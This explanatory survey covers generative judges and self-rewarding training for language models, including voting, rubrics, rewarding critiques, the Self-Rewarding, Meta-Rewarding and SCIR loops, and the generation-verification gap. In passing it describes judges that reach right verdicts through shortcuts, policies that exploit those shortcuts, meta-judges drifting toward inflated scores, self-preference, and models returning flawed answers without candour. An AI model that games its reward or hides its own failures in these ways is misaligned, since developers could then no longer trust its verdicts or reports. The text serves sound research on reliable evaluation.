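A generative judge samples its critique, so the critique may mention the shadow on one attempt and omit it on the next. Developers can run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each verdict had an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right 78% of the time with three runs and 84% with five.

Real gains are smaller because the errors are not independent. Voting reduces the noise in a judge's verdicts but reinforces its consistent mistakes. If the judge has only a 30% chance of being right on a pair, perhaps because the shadow story misleads it, a majority of five would be right just 16% of the time. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter judge in eight areas, and its average accuracy rose from 65.0% with one verdict to 68.1% with five. About half of that gain came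 from one area, following precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.0%. Using 32 votes raised the third-round Self-Taught Evaluator's RewardBench score from 87.5% to 88.7%.

Votes also turn a choice into a graded reward. If p is the share of verdicts that favour A, Mahan and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry formula can be run backwards:

score of A − score of B = ln(p / (1 − p))

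If 22 of 32 verdicts favour A, p is about 0.69 and the difference is about 0.8. The scalar reward model in the first section gave the two Moon answers the same difference.

Each extra vote requires another written critique, which takes a lot of computation when a judge scores millions of answers during training. Yuan and colleagues trained a judge to replace the written text with a much shorter sequence of internal numerical states. With five votes, this judge took between a sixth and a seventh as long as the judge that wrote out its evaluations, and its average accuracy was slightly higher, at 69.0%. Developers have no critique to read during judging, but the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct it afterwards.

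### Judging against a rubric

A rubric gives the judge a fixed list of criteria, so it is less likely to assess warmth in one attempt and length in the next. Developers get these criteria from people, a stronger model, a separate model trained to write rubrics, or the judge itself.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a weighted rubric for each request before any answer existed (*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*). A judge then marked each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and the rubric score was the weighted average of these marks. A second model turned explicit limits, such as a word count, into small programs that check them exactly. The judge also gave each answer an overall mark out of ten. The reward was the average of the three scores, each scaled from 0 to 1, although the researchers lowered the weight of the overall mark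 during policy training.

For the Moon question, a rubric might give a weight of 3 to stating the right cause, 2 to using words a six-year-old knows, and 1 to being pleasant to read aloud. The marks below are invented for illustration.

| | Right cause (3) | Simple words (2) | Pleasant aloud (1) | Rubric score | Two sentences (program) | Overall mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | yes | part | part | 0.75 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
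| Answer B | no | yes | yes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.37 |

This kind of reward scores one answer at a time, so it can show that B missed the request even when there is no better answer to compare it with. The program also counts the sentences, a task language models often get wrong. Weng and colleagues kept the overall mark because separate criteria can miss how an answer's qualities work together, especially when two strong answers meet nearly all the criteria.

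This method raised one judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 66.3% to 78.1%. The largest improvement was again in following precise instructions, from 34.4% to 53.8%. A stronger judge improved less, from 80.0% to 85.1%. Some of the benefit must come from GPT-5, since the judge used criteria from that stronger model.

A judge that uses a rubric can beat one that reasons freely on chat questions and lose to it on mathematics. Two of the judges that Chen and colleagues compared were built on the same Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. RubricRM, which uses rubrics, scored 76% on RewardBench's hard chat questions, while JudgeLRM, which reasons freely, scored 61%. On the mathematics part of RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can tell substance from style, JudgeLRM scored 86% and RubricRM 70%. Different teams trained the two judges on different data, so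 rubrics may not explain the differences. The pattern is still plausible, since a judge can assess a chat answer against a list of criteria but has to work through a proof to check it.

Rubrics also need to be checked. OpenRubrics, a collection of model-written rubrics, keeps only those that led a judge to the verdict in the preference data. A poor rubric can still pass this filter if it happens to favour the right answer. Training that rewards only the verdict has the same problem.

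### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that chooses between two answers can be right without sound reasoning, since guessing will be right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with those in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human raters explained their preferences in writing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. On mathematics problems, the models hardly ever reached right answers by invalid reasoning, because a hard problem has so many possible wrong answers.

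*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a score called rationale consistency. GPT-5 splits each human explanation into separate points, such as "the first answer exceeds the length limit". The judge lists five reasons for its verdict, and another model matches them with the human points. Each reason can match only one point, so a vague reason can't count for several. The score is the average share of human points that the judge's reasons match.

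One test case was a request for advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a game called Tips, telling people to play in advance. The human expert preferred the second set of ads, noting that the first left out the name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, while the second left out "in advance". OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the second set, but o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four points and o3-mini's matched none. Its reasons were instead the emoji, the labels and the heading "Under 100 Characters", and it did not check whether the ads were that short.

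The researchers tested 19 models, and even the best recovered only about 40% of the points human raters made. A low score doesn't prove that a judge reasoned badly, because it may have had good reasons that the rater left out. The paper calls the pattern "deceptive alignment", a term that safety researchers usually reserve for a model that behaves well in training to hide other goals. The experiments show that the models took shortcuts, but give no evidence that they intended to deceive.

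The change during training is stronger evidence than the scores. When the researchers rewarded the judge only for its verdict, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge cited less evidence from the answers and more often made general remarks, such as that one was "more detailed". Such remarks take less effort than checking the answers, and they received the same reward.

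### Rewarding the reasons as well

The most direct remedy is to make the reward depend on the reasons as well as the verdict. Wang and colleagues multiplied the verdict reward, 1 or 0, by a score for the reasons. The score is higher when the reasons cover more of the human points and the matching reasons come earlier. Suppose a rater made three points and the judge gives three reasons, and only the first and third match. The first match counts 1/1 and the second counts 2/3, because two of the first three reasons match. Dividing their sum by the three human points gives 0.56. In the Moon example, the critique about the shadow would now earn more than the one about length. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose to 0.37. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, it rose only from 0.24 to 0.25.

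Both factors were necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

This method needs a human explanation for every training pair, and most preference data has none. Asking a model whether a critique is sound doesn't fill the gap. On 49 critiques that Wang, Wang and colleagues had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it assessed the critique directly, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with a human's. They therefore trained a scalar model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, and used its predictions on pairs that had only labels. They kept updating this model as the judge changed. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy over seven test sets rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second figure, but the seven scores it lists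 average 63.4%.)

A single predicted number can't tell the judge what it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, kept the individual points. They had 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only labels. A large model first turned the human critiques into lists of points that a good critique should cover. A smaller model learned to write such lists from the request and answers alone, so it could supply them for the other 48,000 pairs. A verifier then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's score is:

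q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one. Suppose the list for the Moon example says that B has the wrong cause, that B has three sentences, and that A may be too abstract for a child. A critique that makes the first point, omits the second and wrongly calls A childish scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2), or 0.4. A verdict earns 1 plus a weighted share of q if it is right, and nothing if it is wrong.

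EnGRICH also uses the lists when all of the judge's attempts at a pair are wrong. The rewards are then equal, so GRPO can't learn from them. EnGRICH shows the judge the list and the marks for one failed critique, without revealing the right verdict, and has it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the failed one in the group. In tests with a 12-billion-parameter judge, GPT-5.5 rated the critiques as unreliable for 17% of right verdicts under the full method, compared with 26% when the reward left out the critique score.

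Qin and colleagues built ReflectRM, a judge that uses no human critiques. They sampled several analyses of the same pair of answers and matched one that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong one. The judge learned to choose the better analysis the same way it learned to choose the better answer. In use, it writes eight analyses and picks as an anchor the one whose least certain words have the highest probability. It then compares each of the others with the anchor and decides by a vote among the verdicts of those it prefers.

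This lets the judge ignore careless analyses when voting, without a second model. Its weakness is that the labels for good and bad analyses still come from their verdicts. An analysis that correctly chose A, but only because A was shorter, would count as better in training than one that chose B.

Chen and colleagues developed STEP-GRM, which checks the steps between the rubric and the verdict. The judge writes its own criteria, picks a winner or marks a tie on each, and then gives an overall verdict. A judge rewarded only for its verdict may pick the overall winner first and then mark it the winner on every criterion. To discourage this, the researchers trained a second model, the probe, to decide one criterion at a time. The probe isn't given the overall verdict or the other criteria, and the judge is rewarded for agreeing with it. If A is more accurate than B but no warmer, and the judge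 marks A the winner on both, the probe will probably pick differently on warmth, and the judge loses that part of the reward. During training, the judge also learns from reference rubrics which criteria are worth listing.

On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised the accuracy of the overall verdict from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. STEP-GRM raised overall accuracy to 76.7% and accuracy on individual criteria to 65.8%. A 4-billion-parameter probe trained for this narrow task worked better than an untrained 32-billion-parameter one.

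Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RIGHTDIFF* that a rubric written from the request alone can miss the difference that decides a particular comparison. Their judge first lists how the two answers differ and marks each difference as material or immaterial. For the Moon answers, the cause of the phases is material and the exclamation mark is immaterial. The judge then derives criteria from the material differences and applies them to reach a verdict. To create training examples, the researchers had a large model write the criteria from the request and the list of differences, without seeing the answers. This made it harder for the model to invent criteria to justify an answer it already favoured.

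The reward again multiplies a score for the verdict by a score for how well the judge's points match a reference list. Without a limit on how many points could count, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair, compared with 3.3 with the limit, which raised the chance that some would match. When the judge was trained on verdicts alone, 22.5% of its verdicts on HelpSteer3 were right but lacked matching evidence. The full method reduced this to 4.6%. However, two related Qwen models wrote the reference lists, one for training and the other for testing, so these figures partly measure how well the judge learned to match such models' accounts of why people preferred an answer.

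The table gives the accuracy of judges trained with and without a reward for their reasons. The methods differ in judge size, training data or test sets, so the fairest comparison is between the two figures in each row.

| Method | Judge's parameters | Test sets averaged | Verdict only | Reasons supervised too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency | 14 billion | RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 76.8% | 82.9% |
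| EnGRICH | 4 billion | seven sets | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| ReflectRM, one verdict | 4 billion | four sets | 73.5% | 75.2% |
| ReflectRM, with voting | 4 billion | four sets | 73.5% (no voting) | 76.4% |
| STEP-GRM | 4 billion | RewardBench, RM-Bench | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| RightDiff | 8 billion | RewardBench, RM-Bench | 78.6% | 81.1% |

ReflectRM's headline gain of 3.7 points is the full system's improvement over the untrained model. Training on analyses adds 1.7 points over training on verdicts alone, but only 0.5 points when the judge has 8 billion parameters.

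Each figure in the table comes from the team that proposed the method. The EnGRICH team retrained two of the earlier remedies on its own data and got much weaker results. Rewarding rationale consistency gave 65.9%, the same as rewarding verdicts alone, though it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. Predicting the match with human critiques gave 66.3%. With the larger judge, both did slightly worse than verdict-only training. Several teams independently found that rewarding verdicts alone makes critiques worse, so that finding is well supported. How much accuracy a judge gains from better critiques is less certain.

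Better critiques may matter more when the judge is used to train a policy, because the policy can exploit any shortcut the judge takes. Li, Wang and colleagues trained the same policy with different judges and measured how often it followed explicit instructions. The rate was 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with a verdict-only judge, and 87.1% after training with EnGRICH. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a similar pattern in creative writing, where a policy scored 69% after training with the judge rewarded for its reasons and 62% after training with the verdict-only judge.

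The advantage over a good scalar reward model is smaller. Chen, Huang and colleagues used DPO to train policies on preference pairs chosen by different judges, then averaged each policy's scores on two chat tests. The policy trained on RightDiff's choices scored 48.7%, while the one trained on the choices of Skywork-Reward, a scalar model, scored 47.1%.

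## What happens when a model's own verdicts become its reward?

The judges in the previous section learned from labelled pairs and then stayed fixed while a policy trained on their verdicts. As a policy improves, its answers become less like those its judge learned from, and the judge gains nothing from what the policy learns. Developers can avoid both problems by having the policy judge its own answers. Training then changes both how the model answers and how it judges, so a mistake common to both can pass from one round to the next.

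### One round of the loop

Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AudioRSI*, give a compact version of the loop. Their model answers questions about sound recordings, but the steps are the same for text:

1. The policy writes K answers to one request.
2. A copy of the policy, prompted to act as a judge, compares each answer with all the others.
3. An answer earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Its reward is its average result over the K − 1 comparisons.
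4. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and updates the policy.
5. After a set number of updates, the current policy takes over as judge, and the loop repeats.

As a formula, with r(k, j) standing for the result of answer k against answer j:

reward of answer k = (sum of r(k, j) over all other answers j) / (K − 1)

Suppose the model writes four answers to the Moon question. A is the correct two-sentence answer from the first section, and B is the hide-and-seek story about the Earth's shadow. C correctly explains our changing view of the Moon's lit half, but in only one sentence. D gives the shadow story in two plain sentences. A judge that gets the astronomy right might prefer A to the other three, C to B and D, and B to D.

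| Answer | Wins out of 3 | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, two sentences | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| C: correct, one sentence | 2 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| B: shadow story, lively | 1 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| D: shadow story, plain | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Each comparison gives out one point in total, so the average reward is 0.5 however good or bad the answers are.

The judge is a copy because a judge that changed with every update might score the same answer differently each time. Fan and colleagues replaced theirs every 200 steps, and only if the policy's accuracy on a batch of training questions had not fallen. Their model scored 76.1% on MMAU, a test of understanding speech, music and other sounds. Replacing the judge every 50 steps gave 74.6%, the same as training with no self-judging. Replacing it every 1,000 steps gave 75.1%, as did a fixed judge built from another model. On about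 1,000 questions, these gaps amount to 10 or 15 answers. The researchers ran each setting only once and compared the intervals on this same test, so the results are only weak evidence for regularly updating the judge.

### From written principles to self-reward

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was an early form of this training. A model criticised and revised its own answers using written principles, and the developers trained it on the revisions. A model then used such principles to choose the better answer in each pair, and its choices became the labels for a reward model. The name "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", or RLAIF, comes from this second stage. In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF with training on human labels and found that the two performed about equally well. They also tried using the labelling model's scores directly as reward, which took much more computation.

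In both projects, the source of the reward stayed the same throughout reinforcement learning, as Yuan, Pang and colleagues point out in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They had the policy itself, Llama 2 70B, supply the reward. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, both from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had ranked the answers. The collection had no written verdicts, so a model wrote reasons and scores, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the answers as people had.

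In each round of self-reward, the model wrote four answers to each new request. It scored each answer three times on a five-point scale, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, unless they tied. DPO then trained the next model on these pairs, about 4,000 in the first round and 7,000 in the second. Training on good answers alone, without the rejected ones, didn't help.

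The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 everyday requests. It also shows how often the model's scores ranked two answers the same way people had.

| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers and judging examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
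| After one round of self-reward | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model became a better judge even though neither round included new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because the model got better at following instructions in general, and judging is one instruction-following task. They expected the improvement to level off eventually, but stopped while both measures were still rising.

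The longer answers make the win rate harder to interpret, because judges tend to favour length. But when the researchers compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, their preferences followed the same trend as GPT-4's. Training on its own verdicts did not improve the model's scores on tests with fixed answers. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school maths problems and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. Some loss on other skills is unsurprising, because the training requests came from general conversation.

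### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues trained only on preferences between answers, so any improvement in judging would be a side effect. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University also trained the model's judging directly. They gave Llama 3 8B a third role, the meta-judge, in which it compares two of its own judgements and decides which applies the scoring rubric more accurately.

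In each round, the model wrote seven answers per request and judged each answer 11 times. The researchers used the average scores to form a preference pair of answers. To keep answers from getting longer, they chose the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score and rejected the longest among those with nearly the lowest. To train the judge, they took the answer whose 11 scores varied most, since the model was least sure about it. The meta-judge compared the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and the best and worst formed a preference pair of judgements. The researchers then trained the model on both kinds of pair with DPO.

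The table compares this method with plain self-reward. Both use the same starting model and the same length control. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2 and are corrected for answer length. Judging accuracy is agreement with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of answers, with ties counted as half.

| Round | Win rate, self-reward | Win rate, with meta-judge | Judging accuracy, self-reward | Judging accuracy, with meta-judge |
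|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 52.7% | 55.1% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 55.7% | 58.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 53.0% | 57.4% |

In the fourth round, plain self-reward's win rate rose by only 0.6 points, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, fell from 28.2% to 27.3%. The version with the meta-judge was still improving on both tests.

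The evidence that the meta-judge improved the judging is weaker. The final gap of 4.5 points amounts to about eight of the 170 pairs. In a second test, each model picked its own highest- and lowest-scored answers from a group of seven, much as in training, and both versions finished at about 64.5% agreement with GPT-4. The judge scarcely beats chance on ordinary pairs but does better when it chooses the extremes of a group, which helps to explain how it can train a better policy. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, especially with the meta-judge, but the gain did not last into the later rounds.

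The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, because the meta-judge had developed a strong bias. When two judgements gave different scores, the first meta-judge chose the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. It also increasingly favoured whichever judgement came first. The judge learned to give higher scores, raising its average from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones.

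### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4

Companies now use self-judging to train large public models. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes its use in training a model with a trillion parameters. Programs check the model's answers in mathematics, logic and coding. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compares its own answers in pairs.

Moonshot first trained the model to judge on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the model ranks its answers using three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics describe what Moonshot wants from every answer: clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Prescriptive rubrics forbid opening with praise for the user and explaining why the answer is a good one, because a policy might use either to get a higher ranking from a judge. Moonshot's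 data team writes the third kind for particular types of request. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the model can weigh the rest against its own judgement of quality.

Moonshot also keeps training the judge during this stage, using the policy's latest answers to tasks that a program can check. Continued practice at recognising correct mathematics and working code is meant to improve its judgement of essays and advice as well.

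Moonshot reported that the finished model won 85% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where a model does the judging. In July 2025 it was also the highest-ranked open model on LMSYS Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, after more than 3,000 votes. People therefore liked its answers, but these results reflect everything in its training, so they don't show how much of the effect came from self-judging rather than the checked tasks or the data. They also don't test whether practice on mathematics made the model a better judge of writing.

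Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics, which reward direct answers, in practice penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong", so the model may sound more certain than it should. This matters for a model that judges itself, because an expression of doubt is one of the few signs in an answer that its content may be false.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), programs still check the tasks that can be verified automatically, but DeepSeek no longer trains scalar reward models for the rest. Instead, its developers write or collect requests with rubrics, and the policy acts as the generative reward model, scoring answers against the rubric. DeepSeek-GRM was a separate judge, but in V4 reinforcement learning improves the same network's answers and verdicts together.

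This joint training takes place in specialist models, each trained for an area such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. DeepSeek then trains a single public model to imitate more than ten of these specialists on answers that the public model writes. The public model therefore learns from specialists that judged themselves, but its own last stage of training uses imitation instead of self-judging.

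DeepSeek claims that the method makes scoring highly robust because the judge can use the policy's reasoning, that it performs better than conventional reward models, and that it needs only a minimal set of varied human annotations. It gives no figures for these claims, not even the number of annotations. Its evaluations cover standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but include no section on judging. As with Kimi K2, a strong finished model shows that self-judging is compatible with good results, but not how much self-judging contributed to them.

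### When author and judge share a mistake

The main objection to the loop is that a model may approve its own errors because it can't recognise them. Suppose the model judging the four Moon answers treats the shadow story as correct. It might prefer B to all the others, D to A and C, and A to C. The rewards are again 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, but now training makes both false answers more likely and both true ones less likely. The reward values are the same as when the judge is right, so they can't be used to detect the error. The next judge is a copy of the newly trained policy, which gives the shadow story more often.

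If a judge picks the better of two answers with probability p, training on many such pairs pushes the policy toward better answers with a net strength of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is 0.64 for a judge that is right 82% of the time, zero at 50%, and −0.4 at 30%. A judge with good average accuracy can still have p below 0.5 on some requests, and training on its verdicts makes the answers to those requests worse.

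Self-reward may still work despite this objection. A model that gives the true explanation on one attempt in four may still pick it out when judging all four answers together, and training can then make that explanation its usual one. Yuan and colleagues' model improved in most categories but not in mathematics or logical reasoning, which suggested to them that it was learning to make better use of its existing knowledge.

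None of the studies so far in this section tracked a particular false belief over successive rounds. The meta-judge's growing bias towards high scores is the clearest sign that the loop can amplify an error, though that error was in how it judged rather than in a belief about the world. A model may also favour its own answers for reasons unrelated to their content, a bias called self-preference. Developers have tried to limit shared errors with verifiable tasks, consistency tests and human labels.

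### Adding answers that a program can check

AudioRSI combines self-judging with an answer key. Each training question has four options, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, which can't exceed 1, plus 1 point if it is right. A wrong answer that wins every comparison therefore earns no more than a right one that loses them all, assuming that both follow the required format. Self-judging can still change which right answers the policy learns from most.

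This gives the judge the narrower task of telling good reasoning from a lucky guess. The judge can also check the reasoning against the recording, since it receives the same audio as the policy. In one example, the question was what had probably prompted a man to start singing. The reasoning in one answer was that singing usually follows music, and in the other that he began after some chopping sounds. The judge correctly preferred the second. Three people agreed with the judge in all four cases the researchers examined, including this one, but four cases are too few to estimate how often it is right.

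Fan and colleagues expect self-judging to work less well when the judge cannot verify an answer's premises. The Moon question is such a case. The parent's request contains no evidence about the Moon, so the judge can only check the answer against the same memory that produced it.

Kimi K2's judge is supposed to apply what it learns from checkable tasks to tasks like this. Some evidence supports a limited version of this idea. The critic in the second section that trained only on programming also became fairly good at spotting correct answers in other subjects. But those subjects had objective answers, so we can't infer much from the result about whether the same training improves judgements of tone or of what suits a six-year-old.

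A model that judges without an answer key can have difficulty even in subjects where answers can be checked. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge a solution one step at a time. A single step is easier to assess than a whole solution, but the model can still misunderstand a step both when writing it and when judging it.

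### Trusting verdicts that agree

Another approach is to train only on verdicts that hold up when the model judges in a different way or at a different time. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges inside one model. One is the model prompted for a verdict. The other is the implicit score from the first section, based on how much more likely DPO has made an answer. Over three rounds of self-reward with Mistral 7B, a small open model, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

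The researchers' method, SCIR, has both judges assess each pair of answers. When one judge is confident, training pulls the other towards the confident judge's verdict. The policy learns from a pair only if both judges prefer the same answer. To reduce the effects of prompt wording and answer order, SCIR averages the prompted judge's verdict over two prompts, each run with the answers in both orders.

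The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, for policies that learned from different judges.

| Round | Prompted self-judge | Implicit score | Separate scalar reward model | SCIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 10.4% | 12.1% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 11.4% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 14.2% | 15.9% | 24.9% |

Training with the prompted judge alone produced no net change in the policy's performance. That judge was right on only about 50% of the RewardBench pairs for which it gave a preference, so by the calculation above its verdicts should have had almost no useful effect on average. The judges were right more often on pairs where they agreed, which supports filtering by agreement.

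In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues started from a version of Mistral that already followed instructions well. Plain self-reward raised its uncorrected win rate from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its average answer also grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, and most of the gain disappeared after correction for length. The corrected win rate started at 23.5%, peaked at 26.7% in the first round and then fell to 24.0%. SCIR raised the corrected rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, with nearly all of the gain in the first two rounds.

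SCIR made the answers more appealing to GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, but no more accurate on school mathematics. The first model scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% after. The training data had little to do with mathematics, so this doesn't count heavily against the method. But it means the main results can't show whether agreement between the judges removed factual errors.

*CREAM* (2024) compares how the current model and its predecessor rank the same answers, and relies less on preferences that have changed. The tests used five sets of questions with fixed answers, so the scores don't depend on another judge's preferences. Two rounds of CREAM raised a Llama 3 model's average accuracy from 80.2% to 83.4%. Plain self-reward with the implicit score reached 81.0% after one round but fell to 80.7% after the second, with declines on four of the five sets. Self-reward with a prompted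 judge ended at 77.2%.

These results are the best evidence here that a consistency check can protect accuracy as well as style. They also suggest that the method of judging matters a lot, since training the same model with the prompted judge made it worse.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a judge without training a policy. The judge gives eight verdicts on a pair of answers, each counted as +1 for A or −1 for B. The method adds their average to the average of the labels it assigned to the same pair in earlier passes through the data. If five of the eight verdicts favour A, their average is +0.25. If the earlier labels were B, B and A, their average is −0.33. The sum is negative, so the new label is B, even though most of the latest verdicts favoured A.

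The judge then receives a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label and −1 for each that doesn't. A matching verdict can receive a further 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar in meaning to the judge's other critiques of the pair. When the two averages exactly cancel, the judge learns nothing from the pair.

The average accuracy of a judge with 8 billion parameters rose from 70.9% to 73.5% on five test sets. Training on human labels gave 72.5%, and training on a simple majority of the current verdicts gave 71.7%. Removing the earlier labels lowered accuracy the most, to 70.4%. Across four judges of different sizes, the advantage over human labels averages about 1.3 points in the detailed results, compared with 1.5 in the paper's abstract.

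Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to choose the training data. They removed every pair on which all eight of the untrained judge's verdicts matched the human label, which left the harder pairs. Pairs with doubtful human labels would also tend to survive this filter, which may partly explain why training on the human labels did less well.

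The judge's own labels matched the human ones 80% of the time at the start of training and 92% by the end. When the researchers removed the pairs where the two disagreed and trained again, average accuracy hardly changed, from 73.5% to 73.3%, so the remaining errors did little harm overall on these data. But that average covers many kinds of request and doesn't show what happened on the pairs the judge repeatedly got wrong.

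Like majority voting, all three methods remove random errors better than consistent ones. If a model has learned the shadow story as fact, it will probably choose B under two prompts, in both orders and in successive rounds. Its verdicts will then pass the checks, and ConsistRM will give the model full reward for repeating them.

### A small supply of human labels

Human labels can correct such a mistake if they cover it. A model can also learn a lot about judging in general from them. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, training on the 1,630 judging examples, which came from human data, raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% before the loop began. Two rounds of self-reward then added only 3.0 points.

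A small set of judging examples doesn't work equally well for every model. Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 of them, and the resulting judge performed at chance. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, training Llama 3 8B on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples lowered its agreement with GPT-4 on ordinary pairs from 56.0% to 51.5%. On pairs that the model chose itself, agreement rose from 55.8% to 61.7%. Yuan and colleagues' own model had 70 billion parameters, and larger models may need fewer examples to become useful judges. The experiments differ in their base models and tests, so comparing them can't show how many labels are enough.

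Labels collected before training can help the first judge start well, but developers can't use them to tell whether a later judge has become worse. The Meta-Rewarding model began with human-ranked examples, yet after one round its meta-judge had come to prefer the higher score almost every time. The researchers noticed because they measured the meta-judge's choices and compared the judge's scores with outside verdicts. A developer who relies on self-reward needs some fresh labels to detect such changes, ideally for the policy's newest answers and for the kinds of request where no program can check whether the model is right.

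## Can a model tell when its own answer fell short of the request?

Developers would need fewer human labels if a model reported its own failures. To do so, it must detect that an answer fell short and be candid about it. Suppose a model has written answer B, the hide-and-seek story about the Moon. It may detect that the story runs to three sentences instead of two and still return it without comment, which is a failure of candour. If it has also learned, wrongly, that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, it will call the explanation correct even when it reports honestly. Training a model to be honest could fix only the first problem.

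### When a model can recognise its own bad answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put a number on the generation-verification gap, a model's advantage at recognising good answers over producing them. A model writes many answers to each question, judges them and keeps the ones it approves:

gap = average quality of the answers it keeps − average quality of all its answers

Suppose the model writes ten answers to the Moon question, and four of them give the right cause. If it keeps five answers, including three of the right ones, 60% of the kept answers are right, compared with 40% of all ten, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A gap of zero means that the model's verdicts don't help in choosing answers, and a negative gap means that it tends to keep wrong answers over right ones.

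A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. In the Moon example, the model gained 20 of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is a third.

The researchers had models with up to 72 billion parameters write 128 answers to each question and judge each answer once. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained little or nothing from most methods of judging, even though some of their answers were right. When the judge explained its reasoning before scoring, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in a model's initial training.

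The researchers then had models judge each other's answers. Gaps were larger with stronger judges but smaller with stronger writers, because the stronger writers' mistakes were harder to detect. A model that judges its own answers becomes both a better judge and a better writer as it improves.

The gap also depends on the task. The table shows results for three Qwen models on trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles. For trivia, it shows the better result from two ways of filtering the answers.

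| Parameters | Trivia: right answers | Trivia: gap (points) | Sudoku: right answers | Sudoku: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Judging hardly helps with trivia because the model checks an answer against the same memory that produced it. Sudoku is well suited to judging because checking a finished grid for repeated digits is much easier than solving the puzzle. The largest model's verdicts nearly tripled the share of right answers, but the smaller models couldn't check grids reliably.

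The parent's request combines both kinds of task, so a self-critique is more likely to catch the extra sentence than the false astronomy.

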